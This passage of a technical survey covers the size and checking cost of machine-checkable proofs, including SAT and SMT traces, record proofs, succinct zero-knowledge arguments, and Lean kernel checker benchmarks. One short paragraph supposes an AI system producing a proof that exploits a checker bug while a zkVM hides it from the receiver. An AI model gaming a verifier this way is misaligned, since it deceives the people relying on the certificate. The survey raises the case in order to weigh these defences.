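Some lines add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula. This is safe if a formula that had a solution still has one afterward. For example, a solver can introduce a new variable z that means "a and b", because any old solution still works once z gets the right value. It can also use symmetry to put one particular item in the first of two interchangeable groups. To check such a line, the checker has to consider every clause that contains the opposite of a chosen variable, which can be slow. When Szeider imported a proof about Keller's conjecture, a question about tiling space with cubes, the steps justifying the use of symmetry took 180 of the 199 CPU hours.

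### What hints save and what they cost

*SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (Hajdari and Niederhauser, 2026) uses both kinds of trace on one problem, showing that no system of 11 elements can obey the school rules for addition, multiplication and powers while violating Wilkie's identity. The formula has 63.8 million clauses. One solver took 21 hours and wrote a DRAT trace. The checker drat-trim would have needed more than 50 days to check it, and a second, verified tool ran out of memory. Another solver took 7.59 hours and wrote hints as it went, and the verified checker lrat_isa accepted that trace in 50 minutes. Hints may not account for the whole difference, because the traces came from different solvers.

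Hints make a trace a little more than twice as long. They increased the size of one of the large proofs below from 175 TB to 389 TB and made another about 2.3 times as large.

Some solvers, such as CaDiCaL, write hints directly. For the others, an untrusted program like drat-trim can do the search once and write the hints for a verified checker. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues sped up verified checking by several orders of magnitude by moving this work to the supplier. Drat-trim also no longer needs to be trusted, which matters because Philipp found soundness bugs in three proof checkers, including drat-trim.

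Verified checkers can now be as fast as unverified ones. Philipp's LRAT checker, which AI agents wrote and verified, matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker in the comparison on traces of up to 4.6 GB. With eight threads it took 38% as long. Szeider measured several checkers at roughly 3 to 53 CPU seconds per gigabyte, with lrat_isa the fastest and Lean's checker the slowest.

If every line of an LRAT trace is an ordinary learned clause, the checker reads each hinted clause once, so the work is at most about the number of hints times the length of the longest clause. A receiver can therefore limit the checking time by limiting the size of the formula and the trace, which is another advantage over reflective certificates. For DRAT, *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives a cubic bound, which allows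 the time to grow eightfold when the size doubles.

### The largest proofs

Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither group contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c², but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. In every valid split up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², 7,825 cannot be added to either group. The complete proof, which has to exclude every split, takes up almost 200 TB.

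The problem was divided into a million cases, each solved separately, and a further proof shows that the cases cover everything. The method of division greatly affects the computing time. The standard method would have taken an estimated 300,000 CPU hours in total, and tuning it for this problem reduced this to 35,000.

Compression shrank the traces to 14 TB, which was still too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68 GB file that records only how the solver had divided the cases further. Anyone with this file can regenerate the traces in about 13,000 CPU hours and then check them in 16,000. Szeider reports that the link to the file was dead by August 2026.

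The original check used drat-trim, an unverified program. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later repeated the check with a verified program (*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, 2016). Regenerating the traces took 508 CPU days, adding hints took 871, and checking took 2,608.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gives a much larger proof. It concerns how far one can color the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a given number of colors without giving a, b and a + b the same color, where a and b may be equal. With two colors, the answer is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, 4 must be red, and 3 must be blue. Then 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5. With five colors, the answer is 160, and the proof that 161 is impossible has more than ten million cases.

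This proof takes up 0.88 petabytes as compressed DRAT and 2.18 petabytes as compressed LRAT. Hints compress better than clauses, so the LRAT version would be about 7 petabytes uncompressed. A verified program checked each case separately. The ordinary Unix tools `diff` and `cat` compared and joined the results, so they are also part of the trusted base.

A checker can read a solver's proof trace as it is produced, so nobody has to store the trace. In *Happy Ending* (2024), Heule and Scheucher proved that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Their solver sent its trace straight to the verified checker cake_lpr, which ran on another core and finished as soon as the solver did. The traces for all 312,418 cases totaled 180 TB. Szeider solved the same problem again, producing 174 TB of traces, and he estimates that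 checking took 21% as much CPU time as solving.

Streaming saves storage, but the receiver has nothing to recheck later, so anyone who doubts the result has to repeat the whole computation. The solver also has to wait whenever the checker falls behind. For one 58.7 GB trace, solving and checking together took 347 minutes, 18% more than solving alone.

Two more recent proofs are smaller but still took a lot of computation. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) shows that any 36 people include three who all know each other or nine who are all strangers. Its method splits a case further whenever the trace would exceed 7 GiB, because drat-trim can check a trace of that size with 4 GiB of memory. Szeider's largest complete theorem is that any coloring of the numbers 1 to 312 in red and blue contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones.

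| Problem | Trace | Solving (CPU hours) | Checking (CPU hours) | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | almost 200 TB | 35,000 | 16,000 | drat-trim |
| The same, with hints | 389 TB | 12,200 | 62,600, plus 20,900 to add hints | verified in Coq |
| Schur number five, 2017 | 2.18 PB compressed | 123,000 | 137,000, plus 180,000 to add hints | verified in ACL2 |
| Empty hexagon, 2024 | 180 TB | 17,300 with checking | included | cake_lpr |
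| 36 people, 2025 | 289 GiB | 194 | 132 | drat-trim |
| Evenly spaced numbers, 2026 | 25.9 TB | 4,045 | 1,087 | verified in Lean |

### Typical sizes and checking times

Philipp collected 206 LRAT traces for 90 formulas, 50 of them from a public database of solver benchmarks. The traces average about 100 MB, mostly because of a few big ones. The largest is 4.6 GB, but 141 of the 206 are under 10 MB.

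A solver writes a line for each clause it learns, so a long trace also takes a long time to produce. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) concludes that anyone who could generate a proof can also check it. This is largely true for traces with hints. In four of Szeider's five case studies, turning the traces into Lean theorems took between a quarter and two thirds as much CPU time as solving. In the fifth, Keller's conjecture, it took about four times as much as solving because of the symmetry steps.

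### Proofs from SMT solvers

SMT solvers also handle numbers, functions and other kinds of data, so their proofs need more kinds of steps. Suppose a formula requires that a = b, that p(a) is true and that p(b) is false. A SAT solver would treat these as three unrelated variables and find no contradiction. The SMT solver adds the clause "if a = b and p(a), then p(b)", which the checker confirms with a rule about equality. The contradiction then follows by ordinary SAT reasoning.

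To prove that a set of inequalities is contradictory, the supplier can send one multiplier for each inequality. For x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, the multipliers 1, 1 and 1 are enough. The checker adds the last two inequalities to get x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the first.

The difficult steps are those the solver takes before the main search, such as rewriting formulas and choosing particular values for "for all" statements. When a solver can't justify one of these steps, it leaves a hole in the proof. Philipp's checkers reject any proof that depends on a hole.

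Philipp modified the solver z3 to write such proofs and tested them with Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs by sending formulas to z3. The proofs for all 3,726 formulas from 20 programs passed. Checking them, including a check that Verus had translated its conditions correctly, took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus itself. The ratio of checking time to Verus's time ranged from 0.6 for one large program to 7 for another. The programs included the checkers themselves and examples that Philipp's team had written, so other code may need proof steps that the format lacks.

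The SMT solver cvc5 has its own checker, Ethos. In *Lean-SMT* (2025), Ethos accepted 98% of the proofs. Lean-SMT rebuilds the proofs inside Lean. It has a smaller trusted base than Ethos and usually took at most ten times as long. Several solvers and tools, including the neural network verifier described in *PICID* (2025), share a proof format called Alethe. The usual checker for Alethe, Carcara, is written in Rust and has no correctness proof. Philipp also objects that existing Alethe checking skips some steps.

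A solver can produce a valid proof that refutes a different problem from the one it received, as Philipp found with one SMT solver. A checker therefore has to read the original problem and compare it with the proof's assumptions.

### Proofs about sums

Optimization solvers often reason about sums of true/false variables, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. VeriPB is a proof format and checker for such reasoning. Besides the usual learned clauses, its proofs can include steps that add inequalities. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) gives the example `pol 5 6 +;`, which adds inequalities 5 and 6. If these are x ≥ 1 and 1 − x ≥ 1, their sum is 1 ≥ 2, a contradiction.

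Writing these proofs adds little to a solver's running time. The increase was less than 6% in *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024), which covers simplifying problems before solving them. The median increase was 10.7% in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) and 19% in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), which deals with MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

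Checking a proof takes much longer than solving the problem. For the hitting-set solver, checking took a median of 5.9 times as long as solving, and 712 of 741 proofs passed within the ten-hour limit. For the branch-and-bound solver, the median was 43 times as long, which *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* describes as too slow for practical use. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports that checking took about 10 to 30 times as long on average for problems with several goals.

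The reason is similar to the one for DRAT: solvers leave out details, which VeriPB has to work out before it can pass a fully detailed proof to CakePB, a verified checker. In *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024), CakePB was 6.7 times faster than VeriPB, so most of the checking time went into filling in details. If solvers recorded more of these details, checking time could probably fall considerably, though the proofs would be longer.

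Even slow checking can be worthwhile because it can expose solver errors. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* reports that proof logging revealed nine cases, across four problems, in which the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly returned a solution as optimal. A version of the solver SCIP meant to be exact gave four wrong results.

### Formulas without short proofs

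Some traces are long because the solver searched badly. Others have to be long because the rules of the proof format allow nothing shorter.

Ordinary learned clauses can all be derived with a single rule, resolution, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long in the number of holes. A solver that records only ordinary learned clauses cannot avoid this growth, however well it searches. Szeider's 63 MB trace, for ten pigeons and nine holes, comes from a formula with only 415 clauses.

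Extended resolution, which also allows new variables, has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which Stephen Cook found in 1976. Each proof starts by assuming that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, one to a hole. The last pigeon is removed and the last hole is closed. If another pigeon was in the closed hole, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon left, so n pigeons now sit in n − 1 holes. New variables, one for each pair of a remaining pigeon and a remaining hole, describe this arrangement, and a few resolution steps show that it still obeys the rules. Repeating this leads to two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. The number of clauses in the proof grows roughly with n⁴.

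Adding inequalities gives an even shorter argument. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the variables for all pigeons and holes add up to at least n + 1. Each hole has at most one pigeon, so the same variables add up to at most n. If the formula already states both facts as inequalities, the proof only needs to add them together.

DRAT allows new variables, and Heule and colleagues note that it is as powerful as extended resolution, up to polynomial factors. But the solver has to find useful new variables, and often it doesn't introduce any. All of Szeider's traces that refute a formula consist of ordinary learned clauses.

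A stronger proof format probably can't solve the problem permanently. In the 1970s Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that if NP differs from coNP, no proof system has short proofs of every unsatisfiable formula. A proof system here is any format with an efficient checker, and a short proof is one whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the formula. If such a system existed, every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate that is quick to check, as every satisfiable formula already does, and NP would equal coNP. Most researchers expect that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

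The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular safety claim needs a long proof. The thousands of formulas from Verus all had proofs that were quick to check.

### Safety claims that depend on many cases

Suppose a safety claim is about a system with 30 sensors, each of which is on or off. A proof with one 20-byte line for each combination would take about 21 GB, and each additional sensor would double its size. If someone notices that only three of the sensors affect the claim, eight lines are enough.

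Real proofs can grow even faster. When Szeider went from 17 evenly spaced blue numbers to 18, the traces grew from 2.78 TB to 25.9 TB and the solving time increased by a factor of 18. In *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems*, the traces grew from 5.8 GiB to 289 GiB when the number of strangers rose from eight to nine. A supplier who can certify a small version of a system therefore can't assume that certifying a slightly larger one will be manageable.

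It is also hard to tell whether a long proof could be shorter. Heule and colleagues leave open whether their result on Pythagorean triples has a proof that people can read, or whether the gigantic case distinction is the best there is.

Most of the savings in the record proofs came from people finding better ways to state the problem. For the empty hexagon, a new encoding cut the time for a sample case from 243 seconds to 39. But someone then has to prove that the new formula still expresses the original question. Heule and Scheucher could check the symmetry argument by computer only up to 10 points, and another change only up to 12, while the theorem concerns 30 points. Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues later formalized the argument in Lean. A supplier who shortens a safety proof this way has to include the extra proof in the certificate, or the receiver has to trust the new formula as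 part of the specification.

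## Short cryptographic proofs that a check was done

The receiver may not have to read a certificate, even when nobody can shorten it. In a succinct argument, the supplier runs the checker on the full certificate and produces a short cryptographic proof, or succinct proof, that the checker accepted it. The receiver verifies this proof without seeing the certificate. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), verification can take milliseconds even if the original computation took hours. If the proof also reveals nothing about the certificate, it is called a zero-knowledge proof.

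### From a computation to one equation

Suppose a computation starts with 1 and doubles it twice, and the supplier claims that the result is 4. One common kind of succinct argument works roughly like this:

1. The supplier runs the computation and records it in a table, with 1, 2 and 4 in rows 1, 2 and 3.
2. The supplier turns the rule "each value is twice the one before" into a constraint on polynomials. The polynomial v(x) = (x² − x + 2)/2 equals 1, 2 and 4 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The table obeys the rule if v(x + 1) − 2v(x) is 0 at x = 1 and x = 2, which means that it equals q(x) × (x − 1)(x − 2) for some polynomial q. Here q is simply −1/2.
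3. The supplier sends commitments to v and q. A commitment is a short string that fixes a polynomial without showing it.
4. The receiver picks a random challenge, say x = 10. The supplier answers that v(10) = 46, v(11) = 56 and q(10) = −1/2, with short proofs that these values match the commitments.
5. The receiver calculates 56 − 2 × 46 = −36 and −1/2 × 9 × 8 = −36. The two sides agree. The receiver also asks for v(1) and v(3), to confirm that the computation starts with 1 and ends with 4.

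If a cheat claims that the result is 5, with the table 1, 2, 5, then v(x) = x² − 2x + 2. In that case v(x + 1) − 2v(x) equals −(x − 1)(x − 3), which is not a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2), so the two sides are different polynomials whatever q the cheat commits to. With q = −1, for example, they equal −63 and −72 at x = 10.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a random challenge almost always reveals a false table. Real systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime. If the degree is a million and the prime has 254 bits, a false table passes with a probability of about one in 10⁷⁰. The receiver checks only a few values, even if the table has a million rows.

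The supplier usually computes the challenge itself by hashing the commitments, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can verify later. A dishonest supplier can change the commitments to get a new challenge, but each attempt has the same tiny chance of success.

### Running a proof checker this way

A proof checker performs many kinds of steps, and each kind needs its own constraints. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) designed these constraints for Lean in their system zkPi. It produced succinct proofs for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, within 4.5 minutes per theorem. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues) and *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues) describe similar systems for solver proofs.

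Newer systems avoid most of the manual work by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. Its developers write constraints once for the instructions of a simple processor. The supplier can then compile an existing checker to those instructions, and the table records every instruction the checker executes. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains that the receiver verifies the succinct proof against the public inputs and outputs and an identifier of the compiled program.

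In a student project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran the Lean checker nanoda in a zkVM called SP1. Unlike zkPi, which leaves out some features of Lean, this covers the whole language. They measured three small theorems, two of which appear here:

| Theorem | Method | Time to generate | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple negation implies single negation | Lean, checked directly | none | 1.2 ms | 3 KB |
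| | SP1 | 11.9 s | 58 ms | 2.66 MB |
| | SP1, compressed, zero-knowledge | 909 s | 292 ms | 4.05 KB |
| n + m = m + n | Lean, checked directly | none | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| | SP1 | 120 s | 135 ms | 5.62 MB |
| | SP1, compressed, zero-knowledge | 957 s | 276 ms | 4.05 KB |

Generating the uncompressed proofs took 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as checking the theorems directly. This comparison is rough because the direct check used Lean's own checker instead of nanoda. Verifying the 4 KB proofs took more than 100 times as long as the direct check, so the receiver saves no time on theorems this small.

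The compression step takes about a quarter of an hour for any theorem because it always uses the same 27.6 million constraints. For large theorems, running the checker inside the zkVM would take most of the time. Secrecy doesn't have to add much work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a method from SP1's maker that adds zero knowledge to one family of succinct proofs for about 3% more work.

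Graphics processors help a lot. The company Pi Squared (2024) ran a Metamath checker in seven zkVMs on a machine with 32 processor cores, four graphics cards and 248 GB of memory. The table gives some of its results in seconds, with input sizes in Metamath symbols:

| Input size | SP1 on processor: generate / verify | SP1 on graphics cards: generate / verify | RISC0 on graphics cards: generate / verify |
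|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 7.26 / 0.203 | 0.69 / 0.091 | 0.97 / 0.015 |
| 1,786 | 34.9 / 0.208 | 0.76 / 0.092 | 1.37 / 0.015 |
| 73,862 | 133 / 0.731 | 3.47 / 0.091 | 13.5 / 0.015 |
| 258,135 | 457 / 2.49 | 10.2 / 0.091 | 52.4 / 0.015 |

On the graphics cards, verification took the same time for 39 symbols as for 258,135. On the processor, verification time grew with the input because SP1 ran in a mode that doesn't compress the proof to a fixed size. Pi Squared found that generating shorter proofs takes about 1.6 times as long. The graphics-card tests also used newer versions of the software, so the hardware doesn't explain the whole speedup. Pi Squared didn't time the checker outside a zkVM, so its figures don't show how much overhead the zkVM adds.

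Several zkVMs failed on the larger files because they ran out of memory or exceeded the 15-minute limit. Cairo failed at 21,332 symbols and Jolt at 73,862. Nexus took 512 seconds on the 39-symbol file.

Memory also limits *Ix*, which its developers call "zero-knowledge proof-carrying code" for Lean. In June 2026 its tests covered only theorems light enough for a machine with 128 GB of memory, such as n + m = m + n, according to samuelburnham's *ci* (2026). A run on a lemma about extracting part of a list-like structure ran out of memory before proving started.

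*Ix* projects that a certificate of about 1 KB, verified in under 100 milliseconds, could cover all of Mathlib. It also describes a plan to compress a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 256 bytes with a format called Groth16. These figures are goals rather than measurements, and *Ix* warns against using the current version for any purpose.

Much of the overhead comes from recording every machine instruction. Prunescu (2025), in *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting*, proposes encoding the formal proof itself as arithmetic, without simulating a processor.

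### A weaker guarantee

Succinct arguments can be short even for claims that have no short proof, because they guarantee less than a proof does. For a false claim, there are usually strings that the receiver would accept, but finding one should take more computing power than any attacker has. This is why cryptographers say "argument" instead of "proof". The supplier still needs the full certificate, however long, to run the checker.

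The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved. Some schemes assume only that a hash function is secure, but the shortest proofs, such as those in the Groth16 format, rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Groth16 also requires a setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs.

The trusted base also grows to include the constraints, the software that generates them and the program that verifies the succinct proof. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) treats each stage of a zkVM as a separate trust assumption. If the constraints allow a wrong result for an instruction, a dishonest prover can put that result in the table and still pass.

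LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* reports such an error, a bug in SP1 that let a malicious user prove false statements. In 2026 zkSecurity found seven bugs across SP1 and two other zkVMs, though these affected correct runs, not the rejection of false claims. Researchers are also formalizing the mathematics behind succinct arguments, and Lean's *ArkLib* describes a library of Lean-checked results.

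A bug in the program inside the zkVM is just as dangerous. In early 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the circuit. The proof showed that a simulator had tested the circuit and counted its operations. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company exploited bugs in the simulator to forge a proof that it had a circuit with 8.3 million operations, compared with Google's 17 million. Google's original verification code accepted the forgery. One of the bugs came from skipping a check on the input, presumably because each extra check means that generating a proof takes more computation. Google fixed the simulator, and the forgery didn't affect Google's scientific claims.

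Hiding the certificate makes this kind of attack harder to notice. If an AI system finds a proof that exploits a bug in nanoda, the zkVM will produce a valid succinct proof that nanoda accepted it. A receiver with only 4 KB of cryptographic data can't run a second checker or look for the exploit, as it could with the full certificate. The receiver could instead require the supplier to run several checkers inside the zkVM, but this would multiply the computation needed to generate the proof. The receiver would also have to reject proofs tied to the old program after every bug fix.

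### When the extra work pays

Suppose a receiver can check a certificate directly in ten seconds. With an overhead of 46,000 times, generating a succinct proof takes 460,000 seconds, or more than five days. If verifying the proof takes 0.28 seconds, each receiver saves 9.72 seconds, so about 47,000 receivers would have to verify it before it reduced the total computing time. Faster provers lower this number, but a succinct proof never saves time if the certificate takes less than 0.28 seconds to check directly.

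A succinct proof can be useful even if it doesn't reduce total computing time, because one powerful machine can generate it and much weaker ones can verify it. On a blockchain, where every computer has to keep up, this means that thousands of them don't have to repeat the same work. The same approach could work for a safety certificate for a program that runs on millions of small devices.

The largest certificates would benefit most from a succinct proof, but they also take the most computing time to process. Checking Szeider's theorem about evenly spaced numbers took 1,087 CPU hours. If producing a succinct proof of that check took 10,000 times as long, it would need almost 11 million CPU hours, or about 1,240 years on one core.

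Privacy is another reason to accept the overhead, since a certificate can't be checked directly if the supplier won't reveal it. A proof that a program is safe can disclose much of its source code. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) built and measured a prototype that keeps the system itself secret. One of their examples is a network handshake that must not wait forever for an answer. The public certificate gives each state a limit on how many more waiting steps can follow, and the succinct proof shows that the secret system respects these limits.

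In one of their two schemes, the proof always consists of two short cryptographic values, but the receiver also has to process the public certificate to verify it. Verification took 20 milliseconds for a system with 32 states and 38 seconds for one with about 3,600. With about 6,200 states, the prover ran out of memory.

Their other scheme works with the rules that describe the system instead of listing its states. For the handshake, the prover took about a minute and the verifier ten seconds, even with 32,768 states. But the system has to fit a restricted format of linear rules. Berrang and colleagues also warn that the public rule and certificate can reveal information about the secret system, and in the extreme case a receiver could reconstruct it.

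### Succinct proofs for agent actions

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a succinct proof to selected actions of AI agents, such as approving an invoice. The receiving system would reject any such action that lacks a valid proof of compliance with a formal policy. Unlike the zkVM systems, this design translates the policy directly into polynomials, where 0 means true and any positive number means false. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

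For example, a policy might require that an agent pay exactly the invoiced amount, and pay it to account 17 or account 42:

```
(paid - invoiced)² + (account - 17)² × (account - 42)² = 0
```

If the agent pays 500 for an invoice of 500 to account 42, the left side is 0. If it uses account 43 instead, the left side is 676. If it pays 510 to account 42, the left side is 100.

Policies can also refer to calculations with many steps. The hidden data then has to include every step, each with pointers to the earlier steps it depends on. In Gabbay's example about powers, a table that contains only the correct result 2² = 4 fails, because the step 2¹ = 2 is missing.

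The certificate would contain the action, the public data needed to check it, the succinct proof, and identifiers for the policy, the compiler version and the approved cryptographic settings. Gabbay proves that the translation preserves the meaning of the logic, but reports no proof sizes or running times and leaves benchmarks to future work.

A company that checks its own agent's payments and can see all the data can evaluate the invoice policy directly with a few arithmetic operations. A succinct proof becomes useful when, for example, a customer wants evidence that the payment followed the policy but isn't allowed to see the list of approved accounts. The agent would have to wait for the proof before acting. Pi Squared's fastest results suggest a delay of around a second for a small check on good graphics cards, while Wang and colleagues' compressed proofs took at least 15 minutes.

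*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to provide accountability rather than to shorten the check. An AI system returns an answer with an ordinary machine-checkable proof, and independent validators check the proof. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user commits to the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time, and records this commitment on a ledger that nobody can alter later. The paper demonstrates this with working implementations for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. The method avoids the computation needed to generate a succinct proof, but the commitment doesn't show that the original proof is valid. An auditor can confirm its validity only after the user reveals it, which may be long after the action.

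## The cost of checking large libraries of formal proofs

A receiver can also reduce checking time without cryptography. If many certificates rely on the same lemmas, the receiver can check a library of those lemmas once and then check only what each certificate adds. The time saved depends on how long the library takes to check and how often the receiver must recheck it after a change.

### Elaboration, kernel checking and re-checking

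Building a Lean library involves elaboration and kernel checking. A receiver can also re-check the exported library from the beginning with a separate program.

Elaboration takes by far the most time. In a talk called *Are We Fast Yet* (Ullrich, 2024), the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich broke down the time needed to build Mathlib:

| Part of the build | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Typeclass inference | 45% |
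| Simplifier | 11% |
| Other proof commands | 16% |
| Running Lean programs and other elaboration | 13% |
| Importing and compiling | 5% |
| Kernel | 4% |
| Parsing | 0.2% |

The first four rows are all elaboration and add up to 85%. Typeclass inference searches for structure that a mathematician would take for granted. For example, if x and y are elements of a normed field, Lean has to work out what "+" means in x + y by searching through facts such as "every field is a ring". In the discussion *mathlib4 speedcenter* (Ullrich, 2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard found it "weirdly ironic" that something so trivial to mathematicians takes up so much of the build.

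Building Mathlib took about five hours on a single core in January 2024, so a 4% share for the kernel comes to about 12 minutes. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a server processor could build Mathlib's more than 9,000 files in nine and a half minutes. The build kept about 23 cores busy, for a total of 3.6 core-hours.

Lean's official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to re-check the exported library, about 15% of the 3.6 core-hours. The comparison is rough because the two times were measured on different machines and in different ways. The outside check also includes reading the export file.

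A supplier can send either source files or exported terms. Source files are much smaller, but the receiver has to elaborate them, which takes longer than checking exported terms and means running whatever programs the files contain. To check exported terms, the receiver needs only a checker.

### Mathlib in the Lean Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives the size of the complete Mathlib export as 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines. That is more than 40 times as many lines as Mathlib's source, which has fewer than 2.6 million. In the export, every part of every expression gets its own entry, which refers to other entries by number. James Hanson pointed out in the discussion of the Lean Kernel Arena that even the one-line proof that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 takes 572 lines when exported. Most of those lines probably define the natural numbers, addition and equality.

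The following figures are from the round in progress in late November 2026:

| Checker | Language | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63.0 s | 5.0 GB |
| gruszka | Rust | 77.2 s | 2.7 GB |
| rpylean | Python | 96.3 s | 4.4 GB |
| nanobruijn | Rust | 13.1 min | 6.8 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |

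The Lean Kernel Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions a checker executes, assuming six billion per second, instead of measuring elapsed time. This makes results from different machines comparable. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes correspond to about 12 trillion instructions. A checker that uses several cores, such as nanoda, which runs on four threads in the Arena, can finish sooner than its listed time.

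Nano-lean and gruszka are among the eleven checkers that made no mistakes on the Arena's tests, so their speed does not come from skipping a check that the tests cover. Rpylean is nearly as fast but accepted four invalid proofs.

Progress has been quick. In January 2026, nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official kernel, a lead large enough that Hanson asked how it was possible. Ten months later, nano-lean was 32 times as fast as the official kernel.

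The size of an export gives a rough idea of the checking time. These are some of the official kernel's other results, from Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*:

| Export | Size | Time | Minutes per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard library | 557 MB | 1.85 min | 3.3 |
| Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules | 863 MB | 2.45 min | 2.8 |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 2.3 GB | 9.43 min | 4.1 |
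| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 5.7 |
| "reachability" | 18 MB | 23.5 s | 22 |

The last export takes several times as long to check per gigabyte as the others. Its proofs may rely more on computation inside the kernel, which adds checking time without adding much to the file size.

### What the faster checkers do differently

Nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, attributes its speed to its narrow purpose. Nanoda only has to check exports, while the official kernel is part of a larger system, so nanoda can use simpler data structures and memory management.

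Nanobruijn is a modified copy of nanoda, and Claude wrote all the modifications. The main change is in how it handles variables. Lean's logic replaces variable names with numbers that count outward from the place where the variable occurs:

```
for all x, for all y,  x + y = y + x
for all,   for all,    #1 + #0 = #0 + #1
```

Here #0 refers to the nearest "for all" and #1 to the next one out. This makes renaming unnecessary, but the same variable gets different numbers in different places. Between the two "for all"s, x is #0, so an expression such as x × x + 1 is written `#0 × #0 + 1`. Inside the second "for all", x is #1, so the same expression is written `#1 × #1 + 1`. A simple checker stores both versions and has to build one from the other.

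Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a checker that stores an expression once and attaches to each pointer the amount to add to the expression's variables. Moving an expression under another "for all" takes a single addition, however large the expression is. The checker can also reuse earlier results at a different depth. On Mathlib, it executes 18% fewer instructions than the nanoda checker but uses 15% more memory.

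Another experimental copy of nanoda, sonanoda, avoids some comparisons entirely. Suppose a division function takes a number b, a proof h that b is not zero, and a number a, and the checker has to compare two uses of it:

```
divide(b, h, a)  =  divide(b', h', a')
```

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, but a checker normally confirms first that h and h' prove the same statement. The Lean Kernel Arena explains why sonanoda can skip this step. If both expressions are well formed and b equals b', then h and h' must both prove that b is not zero. The shortcut is safe only if the checker has established that both expressions are well formed.

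The fastest checkers seem to gain most by avoiding unnecessary evaluation. On one test, which judging by its name involves stopping at the first false part of an "and", the official kernel takes 17.5 seconds and nano-lean about 0.04 seconds. On another, the times are 14 seconds and 1.2 milliseconds. But when checking a proof requires multiplying matrices, nano-lean is only about twice as fast as the official kernel, and gruszka is a third slower. The factor of 32 for Mathlib is an average over many kinds of proofs, so it may not apply to a particular safety certificate.

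Lean4Lean is slower partly because it is written in Lean, whose compiler produces slower code than a C++ compiler. It is also not a fully independent check. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, its developers derived it directly from the C++ kernel, so it has the same speedups and probably some of the same bugs.

### Mathematical proofs in other systems

The odd-order theorem states that every group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means one can build it from simple commutative pieces. Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a Coq proof in 2012 after six years of work. With the libraries they wrote for it, the proof has about 150,000 lines, 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems.

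The Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection for Isabelle, is larger than Mathlib. It had more than four million lines in hundreds of entries by 2024.

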